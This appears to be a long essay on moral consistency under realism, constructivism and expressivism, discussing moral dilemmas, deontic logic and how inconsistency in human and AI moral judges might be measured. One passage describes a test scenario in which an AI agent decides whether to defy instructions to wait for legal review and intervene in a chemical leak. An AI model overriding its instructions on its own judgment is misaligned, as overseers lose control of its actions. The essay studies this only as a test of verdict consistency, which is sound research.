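# Consistency as a standard for moral judges under realism, constructivism and expressivism

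## What moral consistency is and how the three accounts understand moral judgment

Moral consistency is the absence of conflict among a judge's moral verdicts and principles. A judge is any person or AI system that gives moral verdicts on cases. A verdict is the judge's answer to one moral question about one case, such as "wrong" or "not wrong". People generally count consistency in a judge's favour, but how much it is worth depends on what a moral judgment is, which philosophers disagree about. Moral judgments may be beliefs about facts that hold whatever anyone thinks (realism), conclusions that follow from a standpoint or a procedure of reasoning (constructivism), or attitudes such as disapproval (expressivism).

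Suppose a judge hears on Monday that a man read his brother's private messages because he feared his brother was in danger, and says the man acted wrongly. On Tuesday the judge hears the same case again, with no new facts, and says the man did not act wrongly. Most people would call this judge inconsistent, but they could mean at least five different things, some worse than others.

### Five things people call inconsistency

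The plainest kind of inconsistency is a pair of contradictory verdicts on one case: the judge maintains that the man acted wrongly and also that he did not. Both verdicts must concern the same question about the same act. "He invaded his brother's privacy, but all things considered it was not wrong" contains no contradiction, and neither does "wrong, but forgivable". The Monday and Tuesday verdicts do contradict each other in content, but the judge may never have held both, since a person who says "not wrong" on Tuesday has usually dropped what they said on Monday. An AI model, by contrast, has no record of Monday's verdict to stand by or withdraw unless someone gives it Monday's exchange.

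A judge can also give different verdicts on two cases with no relevant difference, for instance by condemning the man but excusing a woman who read her sister's messages out of the same fear. R. M. Hare, a philosopher who treated moral claims as prescriptions, thought this a failure of rationality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* explains that, on Hare's view, someone is inconsistent if they commend one thing for its non-moral properties but don't commend another with identical properties. However, people can disagree about which differences are relevant. A judge who thinks that sisters owe each other less privacy than brothers do will deny being inconsistent, and the argument then has to be about whether sisters do owe each other less privacy.

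The same difficulty arises with AI judges. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, then altered the text while keeping the underlying conflict. Small edits, such as changing a trivial detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. As van Nuenen and Sachdeva note, a change in point of view can also change what a reader infers about the social situation, so some of the retold cases were arguably no longer quite the same case.

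Now suppose the judge says that reading someone's private messages without permission is always wrong, and then clears the man. This verdict conflicts with the judge's own principle. Even Ayer, who denied in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that moral utterances are true or false, allowed this kind of criticism. He thought that, given a person's moral principles, others can argue that consistency requires a certain reaction to a particular act, but they cannot argue about the principles themselves. The criticism doesn't determine whether the judge should condemn the man after all or decide that "always" was too strong. The best-known method for making such repairs aims at reflective equilibrium, the state in which a judge has adjusted considered judgments (calm, informed and disinterested ones), principles and background theories until they fit together.

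A judge's principles can be inconsistent before the judge applies them to any case. "Never read another person's private messages" and "always do what it takes to keep your brother out of danger" cannot both be followed when the messages hold the only clue to where the brother is. Even a single principle can produce conflicts. Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, points out that a theory that demands only that people always keep their promises will give conflicting directives in some circumstances, as it would for someone who had promised to be in two places at noon. Sayre-McCord would count the theory as inconsistent even if God had arranged the world so that the conflict never arose, because that arrangement is not part of the theory. The usual remedies are to rank the principles, weight them, or add an explicit procedure for deciding between them.

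Not everyone thinks a remedy is always needed. In one case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a guard makes a mother, Sophie, choose which of her two children will live, so a single precept gives her two conflicting obligations. Some philosophers regard this as a genuine moral dilemma rather than a defect in the precept. In such a dilemma, an agent ought to do each of two acts but cannot do both, and neither duty overrides the other.

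The remaining case is a verdict that changes merely because somebody repeats the question in the same words. In an AI model this is run-to-run variability. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a test close to the Monday-and-Tuesday case, in which three models received identical moral prompts again after gaps of between three days and four weeks. Two Claude models repeated their earlier answers 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, and the third model, Luna, did so 85.6% of the time. Some of Luna's changes probably come from its temperature setting of 1, which leaves a good deal of chance in each answer.

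van Nuenen and Sachdeva also repeated their questions, and their models disagreed with themselves in 4% to 13% of cases. The instability was concentrated in the morally ambiguous dilemmas, and verdicts flipped most easily where the model had blamed nobody. The brother's messages look like a dilemma of that kind, with a real intrusion and a decent motive, so a judge that wavers over them may be quite steady about theft.

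### Changing one's mind and wavering

The judge may have had a reason to judge differently on Tuesday, even without new facts. Gibbard (2007) gives an example in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*. Someone takes the piece of cake I had hoped to have, and I feel a flash of resentment. The resentment may subside when I reflect that they had as much right to take it as I would have had, though I have learned nothing new about the cake. Similarly, the judge may have noticed on Tuesday that Monday's verdict gave no weight to the brother's danger.

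If that is what happened, the judge should withdraw Monday's verdict, give Tuesday's verdict again on Wednesday, and be more lenient towards other people who pry out of fear. A judge who is merely unstable will do none of this reliably. Two verdicts on two days are not enough to tell these judges apart.

Asking for the reason is a weaker test than it seems. Gibbard cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people mostly jump to moral conclusions by emotional intuition and construct the justification afterwards, under the illusion that they reasoned objectively. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva raise a similar worry that a language model's explanation may be a rationalisation fitted to the verdict and may have played no part in producing it. Moreover, if the model and the prompt were identical on both days, the model cannot have reconsidered anything in between. Tuesday's verdict may come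 with an excellent argument, but a third run might return "wrong" with another excellent argument.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, therefore look only at behaviour. They require an AI system's verdicts to stay fixed while the morally relevant features of a situation do, and to respond when those features change. If a single relevant quantity grows and all else stays the same, the system may keep one verdict throughout or switch at some threshold, but it may not switch back and forth.

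In one of their three scenarios, an AI agent monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will do harm. The researchers raised the harm in five steps, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. An agent that waits at the lower steps and intervenes at the higher ones has a coherent policy, whether or not it is a good one, but an agent that intervenes, waits and then intervenes again as the harm grows does not. The researchers also reworded the scenarios without changing anything morally important. At a single step, rewording alone could shift the rate of a given verdict by as much as 99 percentage points. None of the nine frontier models in the study showed a coherent policy across all three scenarios.

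This test measures how verdicts vary from case to case, so it would not by itself distinguish a change of mind between Monday and Tuesday from random variation. It has the advantage of not treating every change of verdict as a fault. A judge that said "wrong" however much danger the brother was in would be steady, but it might be ignoring the danger.

### Consistency and coherence

Coherent judgments must be consistent and must also support and explain one another, though philosophers often use "consistent" and "coherent" interchangeably. Sayre-McCord defines coherence precisely for moral theories, with three requirements. The principles must be consistent, a path of justification must connect each principle to all the others, and the theory must be complete, which means that it answers every moral question that is legitimate by its own standards.

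A judge who holds both the rule about private messages and the rule about protecting one's brother can remove the conflict between them by adding that protection comes first. But if the judge cannot justify this ranking, the set of rules is consistent without being coherent. Traditional utilitarianism is more coherent because its one principle, roughly "maximize the good", settles every conflict, justifies all the lesser rules and answers every moral question.

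A theory could meet all three of Sayre-McCord's requirements without yielding one moral evaluation that anybody finds plausible, because the requirements concern only how its principles relate to each other. A wider notion of coherence also includes verdicts about particular cases, so that a principle gains support from the cases it explains. Sayre-McCord thinks that moral philosophers overrate coherence, and argues that if they insist on it in the theories they actually work with, they guarantee that those theories are wrong.

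### Realism, constructivism and expressivism

Realism is the view that some moral judgments are true, and true independently of what anyone thinks or would think. Not all realists include this independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), they agree only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of the claims are true. David Enoch defends the stronger view in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*. Enoch observes that top hats would not be out of fashion if everyone wore them, but smoking would still cause cancer if everyone thought it harmless. Enoch holds that gender-based discrimination, likewise, would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. Enoch concedes that this shows only what moral talk aspires to, and that whether there are any such truths is a separate question. If there are, then in a moral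 disagreement one side is right and the other wrong, and the same goes for a judge who disagrees with an earlier self. For a realist, the problem with the Monday and Tuesday verdicts is that one of them is false, however sincere the judge was on both days.

Constructivists accept that moral judgments can be correct, but they think a judgment is correct because it follows from a practical standpoint or a suitable procedure of reasoning. Christine Korsgaard holds that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructivism in Metaethics*, 2011), whereas realists think the procedures are correct because they track the answers. Sharon Street holds that the truth of a normative claim consists in its "being entailed from within the practical point of view" (quoted in Schwartz and Velasco 2019). Korsgaard expects proper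 reflection to lead everyone to the same moral principles, but Street does not, and she accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued suffering above all would have reason to torture people.

On Street's view, a standpoint that has not changed and contains no conflict cannot entail both verdicts, so at least one of them does not follow from it. But if the relevant standpoint is the judge's own, and the judge's values really did change overnight, Street's view seems to allow that each verdict was correct on its day. Schwartz and Velasco challenge Street on whose standpoint counts. They ask whether "the practical point of view" belongs to the particular person or to agents in general, and argue that ordinary claims about what a person has reason to do follow from neither.

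Expressivism is the view that moral judgments are attitudes, such as disapproval or planning, and do not describe the world. In Ayer's early version, "stealing money is wrong" states nothing and only expresses a feeling, much as "Stealing money!!" would. Ayer wrote that someone who disagrees with him about stealing "cannot, strictly speaking, contradict me". By the same reasoning, the judge on Tuesday does not contradict the judge on Monday, because only the feeling has changed.

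Gibbard's later version of expressivism can better explain the conflict between Monday's and Tuesday's verdicts, because it likens thoughts about what one ought to do to plans. To think an act wrong is, roughly, to think that it warrants resentment from others and guilt in the person who did it, and judging which feelings an act warrants is somewhat like planning how to feel about it. On this account, the verdicts conflict because Monday's is a plan to resent what the man did, Tuesday's is a plan not to, and nobody can carry out both. This assumes that judging an act "not wrong" involves more than having no plan to resent it, and explaining what more it involves is the expressivist's negation problem.

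Anyone deciding what a judge's inconsistency shows should take five questions in order. The first is what counts as an inconsistency, since a conflict between principles may not be a fault. The second is why inconsistency matters. A realist will look for a false verdict, and an expressivist for a clash of attitudes. The third, which depends on the first two, is how to measure it. A flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes between two versions or two runs, is easy to compute but means little until someone has said which kind of conflict it is supposed to detect. The fourth is how to reduce inconsistency, which may make the verdicts steadier without making them better. The last is the practical decision, which is often whether to rely on a judge who calls an act wrong every time or on one who wavers.

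## Whether conflicting duties make a judge inconsistent

When a guard forces Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, a judge may say that she ought to save each child, while knowing that she cannot save both. These two duties contradict each other only when combined with further principles about duty, which the judge might not accept. Many moral philosophers have nevertheless thought that such an answer must be inconsistent.

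Jean-Paul Sartre described a less symmetrical case. A student wanted to join the Free French to avenge his brother, who was killed in the German offensive of 1940. But the student's mother lived with him, and he was her only consolation. Staying would certainly do her some good, but joining might contribute nothing to the war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people think his only real problem is that he can't foresee the consequences. On their view, he ought to go if he knew he would make a difference against the Germans, and stay if he knew he wouldn't. It is hard to say anything similar about Sophie, because both of her duties come from the same precept, and a precept can't override itself.

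### Two duties without a contradiction

In deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, O(A) means "the agent ought to do A". Let A be joining the Free French and B be staying with his mother. A judge who thinks the student has both duties accepts O(A) and O(B), and also accepts that the student can't do both. The judge hasn't accepted the negation of O(A), which is ¬O(A), "it is not the case that he ought to join".

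The difference between O(¬A) and ¬O(A) is easy to miss in English. "He ought not to join" normally means O(¬A), that he has a duty to stay out of the army. "It is not the case that he ought to join" means ¬O(A), that he has no duty to join, as when he is free to do as he likes. O(A) contradicts ¬O(A), but O(A) and O(¬A) do not contradict each other, at least not by their form. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, compares them to "it is possible for me to leave the room" and "it is possible for me not to leave the room", which are usually both true. W. D. Ross, who thought that real duties could never conflict, seems to have overlooked this when he called "I ought to keep the promise" and "I ought to break it" inconsistent.

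The same point holds for verdicts of "wrong" and "not wrong". If the student has a duty to do something, it is wrong for him not to do it. A judge who finds a genuine dilemma therefore judges it wrong to leave the mother and wrong not to join. These verdicts do not contradict each other, because the judge has not called either option both "wrong" and "not wrong".

### The contradiction from deontic consistency

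One can derive a contradiction by adding two principles. The first, deontic consistency, is that no act is both required and forbidden. The second is that if an act is a duty, so is whatever it requires. For example, if the student ought to join, and joining means leaving France, he ought to leave France. In the table, C means "can" and □ means "it is physically necessary that".

| Line | Symbols | In words | Basis |
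|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(A) | He ought to join. | The dilemma |
| 2 | O(B) | He ought to stay. | The dilemma |
| 3 | ¬C(A & B) | He cannot do both. | The dilemma |
| 4 | □(B → ¬A) | Necessarily, if he stays, he does not join. | Line 3 |
| 5 | □(B → ¬A) → (O(B) → O(¬A)) | If staying requires not joining, then if he ought to stay, he ought not to join. | Duty passes to what an act requires |
| 6 | O(¬A) | He ought not to join. | Lines 2, 4, 5 |
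| 7 | O(A) → ¬O(¬A) | If he ought to join, it is not the case that he ought not to join. | Deontic consistency |
| 8 | ¬O(¬A) | It is not the case that he ought not to join. | Lines 1, 7 |

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. Anyone who believes in dilemmas has to reject line 5 or line 7.

Line 7 is hard to reject because deontic consistency follows from two principles that look almost like definitions: whatever is obligatory is permissible, and an act is permissible exactly when there is no duty to refrain from it. E. J. Lemmon, a logician who believed in dilemmas, admitted that a deontic logic without deontic consistency contains little but truisms and paradoxes.

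Most defenders of dilemmas therefore reject line 5, and there are independent reasons to doubt the principle behind it, that duty passes to what an act requires. In the Good Samaritan paradox, I ought to help an injured stranger, which I can't do unless somebody is injured, so it seems to follow that somebody ought to be injured. However, McConnell (1978) points out in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* that Lemmon and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen both accepted this principle, although they believed in dilemmas. If they accepted it in the strong form used here, they had to give up deontic consistency.

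A judge may be able to avoid the inconsistency while giving up less. In standard deontic logic, a duty to do one thing implies a duty to do another only if doing the first logically requires doing the second. Staying and joining are logically compatible, since the Free French might have been recruiting in the student's mother's street. A judge could therefore accept the principle in this weaker form and block line 5. But joining doesn't logically require leaving France either, so this judge would need some other reason to say that a student who ought to join ought to leave.

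### The contradiction from "ought implies can"

Philosophers have argued much more about another derivation. It uses the principle that people can do whatever they ought to do ("ought implies can") and agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do A and ought to do B, you ought to do both.

| Line | Symbols | In words | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(A) | He ought to join. | The dilemma |
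| 2 | O(B) | He ought to stay. | The dilemma |
| 3 | ¬C(A & B) | He cannot do both. | The dilemma |
| 4 | O(A & B) → C(A & B) | If he ought to do both, he can do both. | "Ought implies can" |
| 5 | (O(A) & O(B)) → O(A & B) | If he ought to do each, he ought to do both. | Agglomeration |
| 6 | O(A & B) | He ought to do both. | Lines 1, 2, 5 |
| 7 | ¬O(A & B) | It is not the case that he ought to do both. | Lines 3, 4 |

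In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams blamed agglomeration, as did van Fraassen (1973). Williams thought that people who understand such a conflict believe they ought to do each thing but don't believe they ought to do both, just as they can do each but can't do both.

Giving up agglomeration altogether goes too far, as Beirlaen (2011) argues in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*. Suppose Smith's country requires him either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and Smith, a pacifist, ought not to fight. Plainly he ought to perform the alternative service. But to derive this in standard deontic logic, we need agglomeration to combine his two duties into one duty both to fight or serve and not to fight. Beirlaen proposes to let O(A & B) follow from O(A) and O(B) provided that the agent can do both. Someone who has promised to be at the gym at 7pm and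 at the airport at 10pm ought to do both. If both promises are for 7pm and the places are far apart, the person still has each duty, but no duty to do both.

This repair seems right, but it doesn't affect the derivation from deontic consistency, which doesn't use agglomeration. A judge who believes in dilemmas needs to answer both derivations.

Lemmon (1962) gave up "ought implies can" instead. Lisa Tessman has done so more recently, explaining in *The Impossible Demands of Morality* (Blog of the APA, 2017) that some moral requirements are non-negotiable and remain in effect even when overridden. There are also reasons to doubt the principle that don't involve dilemmas. Suppose Adams ought to meet Brown in a bar at five, but stays at work until he can no longer get there in time. If "ought" implies "can", he seems to have freed himself of the duty by ignoring it. Beirlaen replies that people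 who deliberately make themselves unable to do their duty lack the rationality that morality presupposes. This seems to me to avoid the case rather than explain what Adams still ought to do.

McConnell and Earl Conee keep all the principles and deny that there are any dilemmas. Conee found the idea of two unconditional duties conflicting "absolutely, unconditionally, and not merely prima facie incredible". On this view, one of the student's duties overrides the other, whether or not anyone can tell which. In Sophie's case, where nothing favours either child, opponents of dilemmas usually say that her duty was to save one child or the other, O(A ∨ B), and that she fulfilled it. People already think this way about a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, but this reasoning is less comfortable when the guard makes Sophie pick out a child to die.

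### Marcus's test

The derivations concern one agent at one moment. Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980), a logician who thought that dilemmas were real, asked whether a set of rules that produces them must be inconsistent. She defined rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there. Logicians similarly call a set of sentences consistent if all of them could be true together.

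The precept that requires Sophie to save each of her children passes Marcus's test, because she could obey it in a world without the guard. Even a single rule that people must always keep their promises passes, since people might never make promises that clash. The test does exclude some sets of rules. Williams imagined a man who thinks he ought not to take part in any blood sport, as such, and that he ought to go foxhunting, as such. He couldn't obey both rules in any world.

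The obvious objection is that people have to act in the actual world. A defence attorney must keep her client's confidences, but she must also be candid with the court, which includes telling it if her client commits perjury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it does not help her to know that both rules could be obeyed in a world where clients never lie.

I think the complaint is justified, but it is about guidance rather than consistency. A theory can fail to guide people by recommending incompatible acts or by recommending nothing, and a theory that recommends nothing hardly contradicts itself. Someone assessing a judge should therefore distinguish inconsistency from failure to guide. A judge who tells the attorney that both duties bind her may be consistent and still not help her decide what to do.

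### Guilt, advice and doubt

So far, a judge can believe in dilemmas without contradiction by giving up a principle or two. Whether anyone should give them up depends on whether there are any dilemmas. Williams and Marcus both thought that guilt was evidence that there are. The student will rightly feel remorse whether he abandons his mother to join the Free French or stays with her and leaves the fight to others. Since remorse is appropriate only in someone who has done wrong, he does wrong whichever he chooses.

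McConnell objects that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Everyone agrees that the student should feel bad, but the appropriate feeling might only be regret, which, unlike remorse, does not involve believing that one has done wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. Insisting that the student should feel remorse rather than regret already assumes that he did wrong.

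Moreover, guilt can probably be appropriate even when someone has done nothing wrong. In an example of McConnell's, Bill is driving carefully, with the right of way, when a seven-year-old boy on a sled skids under his car and dies. Bill feels guilty although he did nothing wrong, and we would find him hard to understand if he calmly observed that it wasn't his fault and that he owed the parents no apology. Apologies don't prove wrongdoing either. Ross thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise to help a person in need should make it up to the promisee, although breaking the promise was right.

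Williams later made a broader complaint, which Queloz (2024) sets out in *Moralism as a Dualism in Ethics and Politics*. What Williams called the morality system combines agglomeration with "ought implies can", which guarantees that obligations never really conflict. Anyone who does what is morally best is then beyond moral reproach, and nothing other people lose by it can count as a moral loss. That would be a bad result, but opponents of dilemmas can avoid some of it by agreeing with Ross that the promisee is owed something and denying only that the promise-breaker did wrong.

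McConnell also argues against dilemmas. People in the student's position ask for advice and afterwards wonder whether they did the right thing, and both reactions seem reasonable. But if the student is in a genuine dilemma and knows that he has both duties, he already knows he ought to do each of them, so he has nothing left to ask or wonder about.

The natural reply is that the student can't be sure his dilemma is genuine, so he should check. McConnell answers that if people can never be sure, nobody can identify a genuine dilemma, and there is little reason to believe in any. If they can sometimes be sure, defenders of dilemmas have to say when people should stop asking for advice, and they will end up dismissing a good deal of sensible doubt. This argument is strong for the student, whose two duties differ in ways that a wise friend might help him weigh. It is much weaker for Sophie, because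 a friend could probably tell her nothing that would help her choose.

### Whether dilemmas would be unfair

Sayre-McCord accepts that logic alone won't settle the matter, because believers in dilemmas can always reject one of the principles. He offers a moral argument instead, starting from the reaction that calling Sophie a wrongdoer blames a victim for failing to do the impossible. A god who made it impossible for people to keep all his commandments, and then condemned them for breaking some, would be treating them unfairly.

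Any moral theory that allows dilemmas and also implies that it is unfair to demand the impossible has what Sayre-McCord calls a "fairer counterpart". The counterpart is the same theory, except that it requires A or B wherever the original would require both of someone who can't do both. Nearly all the reasons for believing the original are also reasons for believing its counterpart, which is better by the original's own standards. So we should believe the counterpart, which doesn't allow dilemmas.

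One objection is that this tells us what a better morality would be without improving our account of what morality is. If we worked out what the law is and then thought of a fairer one, we wouldn't conclude that we had got the law wrong. Sayre-McCord replies that morality is different, because working out what it requires includes working out which principles deserve our allegiance. If we found a morally better set of principles, we would therefore have reason to doubt that our earlier ones were really the principles of morality.

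How convincing this argument is depends on what one thinks moral judgments are. It suits a constructivist, for whom the correct principles are the ones that suitable reasoning would endorse. A realist who thinks that moral truths hold whatever anyone would endorse may wonder why those truths should be fair. Sayre-McCord himself concedes that the argument doesn't work against theories whose most basic principles entail incompatible duties, and he is torn about whether it makes sense to call morality itself fair or unfair.

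On the counterpart theory, Sophie would fulfil her duty by saving either child, but she may also have a duty to make such a choice in a way that reflects what is at stake. The theory therefore doesn't imply that she might as well have tossed a coin.

### What realists, constructivists and expressivists can allow

Williams thought that moral conflict counted against realism. When I discover that two of my beliefs conflict, I conclude that at least one is false, and once I know which, I drop it without regret. But when two of my desires conflict, I may act on one and still feel the pull of the other. Williams thought that moral conflict was more like a conflict of desires, since the student who decides to join doesn't conclude that he was mistaken about his duty to his mother. Williams took the argument further in "Consistency and Realism".

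Philippa Foot defended realism in *Moral Realism and Moral Dilemma* (1983) by separating two uses of "ought". It can mean that someone has an obligation, or that something is the best thing for them to do all things considered. The student can have two obligations at once, and deciding what is best doesn't cancel either, so his lingering belief that he has a duty to his mother may be true. Sinnott-Armstrong's *Moral Realisms and Moral Dilemmas* (1987) uses the plural "realisms" in its title, and much does depend on which realism is meant. A realist who thinks that there is exactly one right act in every situation can't accept any genuine dilemma. But realism as such doesn't require that, and "he ought to join" and "he ought to stay" could both be true whatever anyone thinks. Matchett (2011), in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, likewise argues that if conflicts arise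 because the world is messy, they don't show that there are no moral facts to discover.

Realists can also say that the student doesn't know which duty prevails. McConnell compares him to a historian who has evidence for two incompatible hypotheses but needn't doubt that one of them is correct.

Constructivists disagree about whether duties can conflict. Kant, whom many of them follow, thought a conflict of duties was inconceivable, because two opposite rules can't both be necessary. Tessman (2016), in *Moral Failure*, argues that the process of construction that gives moral requirements their authority need not remove the conflicts between them. If correctness depends on a person's own standpoint, as Sharon Street holds, it seems that a parent who values each child without limit could have a standpoint from which both duties follow. That standpoint may or may not count as free of conflict.

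For expressivists, the answer depends on which attitude a moral judgment expresses. Tanaka (2024), in *The Logical Possibility of Moral Dilemmas in Expressivist Semantics*, examines Mark Schroeder's system, in which calling an act wrong expresses being for some response to it. If that response is blaming, one can be for blaming the student if he leaves and for blaming him if he stays, just as Sophie might blame herself whichever child she saved. If the response is avoiding, the two judgments clash, because nobody can avoid both leaving and not leaving, and the dilemma looks like an inconsistency. Tanaka warns expressivists against choosing blame merely to allow for dilemmas, because claims about what people express when they call something wrong need psychological evidence.

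Patricia Marino raises a related problem in *Expressivism, Logic, Consistency, and Moral Dilemmas* (2006). Expressivists commonly explain logical inconsistency as a conflict between attitudes. Someone in a moral dilemma also has conflicting attitudes, so expressivists need to say why only some of these conflicts are logical mistakes.

### How to score a judge who reports two duties

A judge who says that someone had two binding duties, and could not fulfil both, should not be marked inconsistent for that alone. Nor should a judge who says "I don't know which duty matters more", which is an admission of ignorance and not a dilemma. The judge should be marked inconsistent in any of these cases:

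- The judge affirms and denies the same duty, for instance by saying that the student ought to join and that he has no duty to join.
- The judge says that neither duty overrides the other, and also says of the same case that one does.
- The judge's principles could not all be obeyed in any possible world, like those of Williams's foxhunter.
- The judge also accepts every principle needed for one of the two derivations. The scorer has to ask about these and not take them for granted, since serious philosophers have rejected most of them. Even then, the contradiction doesn't show whether the judge should give up a principle or the dilemma.

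A test works better if it asks separately whether joining would be wrong and whether staying would be wrong. If it asks only "Should he join or stay?", a judge who thinks the duties are equal has to pick one, and may pick the other next time without having changed any moral view. With separate questions, a judge who believes the student faces a genuine dilemma should answer "wrong" to both. One who thinks he need only do one or the other should answer "not wrong" to both, and one who thinks a single duty prevails should answer "wrong" to one and "not wrong" to the other. Any of these patterns is consistent if the judge keeps to it. A judge who calls joining wrong on one run and not wrong on the next has given contradictory verdicts, however hard the case is.

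## Why realists treat inconsistency as a sign of error

Suppose a judge says on one run that it would be wrong for Sartre's student to join the Free French, and on the next run that it would not be wrong. If realists are right that moral claims describe facts, these verdicts cannot both be true, so at least one is mistaken. We can tell this without knowing whether joining would be wrong, just as we can tell that at least one of two clocks showing different times is wrong without knowing the time.

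The inference from inconsistency to error works only if moral verdicts can be true or false in the way a clock reading can. Bernard Williams tried to explain what difference this makes.

### Assertions and orders

Williams's 1966 paper *Consistency and realism*, later reprinted in his *Problems of the Self*, compares assertions with orders. Two orders are inconsistent if nobody could obey both. Suppose one officer orders Smith to sweep the yard this afternoon and another orders Smith not to. The first may have an excellent reason for wanting a clean yard, and the second an equally good one for wanting Smith to rest. The conflict is a problem for Smith, but neither officer has to reconsider anything. If instead one officer states that Smith swept the yard yesterday and the other denies it, one of them believes something false. There must then be something wrong with that officer's reasons,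 even if they looked good.

The contrast also holds within one person. An officer with good reasons for each of two conflicting orders can resolve the conflict by giving one and keeping quiet about the other. Keeping quiet doesn't help someone with contradictory beliefs, because the beliefs are faulty whether or not anyone hears about them.

Williams thought that rules were more like orders. Suppose an institution's rules require one thing of Catholics and something incompatible of Socialists, and a Catholic Socialist turns up. The administrators may reasonably do nothing, since such people are rare and the rules otherwise work well. But someone who believes that all A's are B's and that no C's are B's, and then finds something that is both an A and a C, cannot reasonably ignore it, because one of the generalisations is false.

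Williams concluded that the demand for consistency in assertions has no exceptions, whereas the demand for honesty does, since some lies are justified. He explained this by arguing that assertions aim at truth, which must mean aiming to fit an independent order of things. If "true" were only a word for agreeing with people, he saw no reason why we shouldn't also use it to agree with commands.

A realist about ethics has to think that when two moral judgments are inconsistent, at least one must be given up. People who reject realism can still object to inconsistency, for instance because nobody can follow inconsistent advice, but their reasons are practical, and other practical reasons can outweigh them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, rationality requires people to see conflicts between beliefs as ultimately eliminable, but doesn't require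 them to see ethical conflicts that way. Williams took this difference as some reason to think realism is false.

This last step is much weaker than the rest, because the conflicts Williams had in mind are mainly between duties, which need not contradict each other. Foot replied that irreconcilable obligations no more support anti-realism than clashing social engagements do. Someone who has accepted two dinner invitations for the same evening really has accepted both. In a 1972 note, Williams admitted that his papers had left the relation between inconsistency and conflict unclear. Realists can still accept what he wrote about contradictory assertions without accepting his case against realism.

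### How many verdicts must be wrong

Contradictions also put a minimum on how often a judge is mistaken. Suppose a judge hears 100 pairs of morally equivalent cases, so the same verdict is right for both cases in a pair. If the judge gives different verdicts in 20 pairs, at least one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts (10%) are wrong. In general, if D out of N pairs receive different verdicts, the error rate is at least D/(2N).

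If the only possible verdicts are "wrong" and "not wrong", the number of mistakes also has a maximum. Exactly one verdict in each of the 20 differing pairs is mistaken, and in each of the other 80 pairs the verdicts are either both right or both mistaken. The judge has therefore made between 20 and 180 mistakes.

A judge with no differing pairs could have made anywhere from 0 to 200 mistakes. For example, a judge who answered "not wrong" to everything, including murder, would have no differing pairs. The calculation can therefore show that a judge makes mistakes, but not that a judge is reliable.

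The same reasoning applies to repeated questions. If a model calls an act wrong on seven runs out of ten and not wrong on the other three, at least three verdicts are mistaken. But the formula for pairs holds only when no verdict belongs to more than one pair, and tests often don't meet this condition. When a researcher compares one original case with ten reworded versions, and all ten receive the opposite verdict, the original verdict may be the only mistake.

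This also assumes that the cases in each pair are morally equivalent. If five of the 20 pairs that received different verdicts turn out to contain a morally relevant difference, the proven minimum falls from 20 mistakes to 15.

### Cases with no single right answer

The calculation also assumes that every case has one right answer, which a realist need not believe. "Wrong" may be vague in the way that "tall" is. If a man reads his brother's messages because he is slightly worried, his act may be neither definitely wrong nor definitely not wrong, and there may be no further fact to discover. Williams observed that when people say something both is and isn't so, we often take them to be describing a borderline case rather than contradicting themselves.

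The effect of indeterminacy on the minimum error rate depends on how a judge ought to treat indeterminate cases. Suppose that 12 of the 20 differing pairs are indeterminate. If either verdict is acceptable in an indeterminate case, those 12 pairs contain no mistakes, and the minimum falls to eight mistakes, or 4%. But if neither verdict is true and the judge should have declined to give one, both verdicts in each of the 12 pairs are mistaken, and the minimum rises to 32 mistakes, or 16%. Matching verdicts on indeterminate cases would also be mistaken.

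This is a serious problem in practice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models are least consistent on morally ambiguous dilemmas, so the pairs that receive different verdicts probably include a disproportionate number of indeterminate cases. But if the dilemmas are merely difficult, and have right answers that nobody can find, the original minimum of 10% still holds.

### Which verdict to give up

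Even when a contradiction proves that a judge has made a mistake, it doesn't show which verdict is wrong. Williams described someone who hears two people contradict each other, is already fairly sure that the first is right, and therefore rejects what the second said. The contradiction helps justify that rejection, but the listener's confidence in the first speaker had to come from something else.

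Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found this problem in AI judges in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They asked six models whether a chatbot's replies broke any of 57 rules they had simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each model considered the rules both one at a time and all together. If breaking any rule counts as breaking the ruleset, the two methods should give the same result.

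In one scenario, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot said it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw all the rules. The six judges contradicted themselves in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios when there were two rules, and in 40% to 80% when there were 57. They were usually more lenient when they saw the rules together.

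The judges may have been too strict with single rules or too lenient with the whole set. Liao and colleagues trained one model to adjust its verdicts on the whole set to match its verdicts on single rules, but they accept that training it in the other direction would have been equally valid. Some of these verdicts may also be compatible. Courts read the provisions of a law together, so a rule may properly mean something different alongside 56 others than it does alone.

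### The preface paradox

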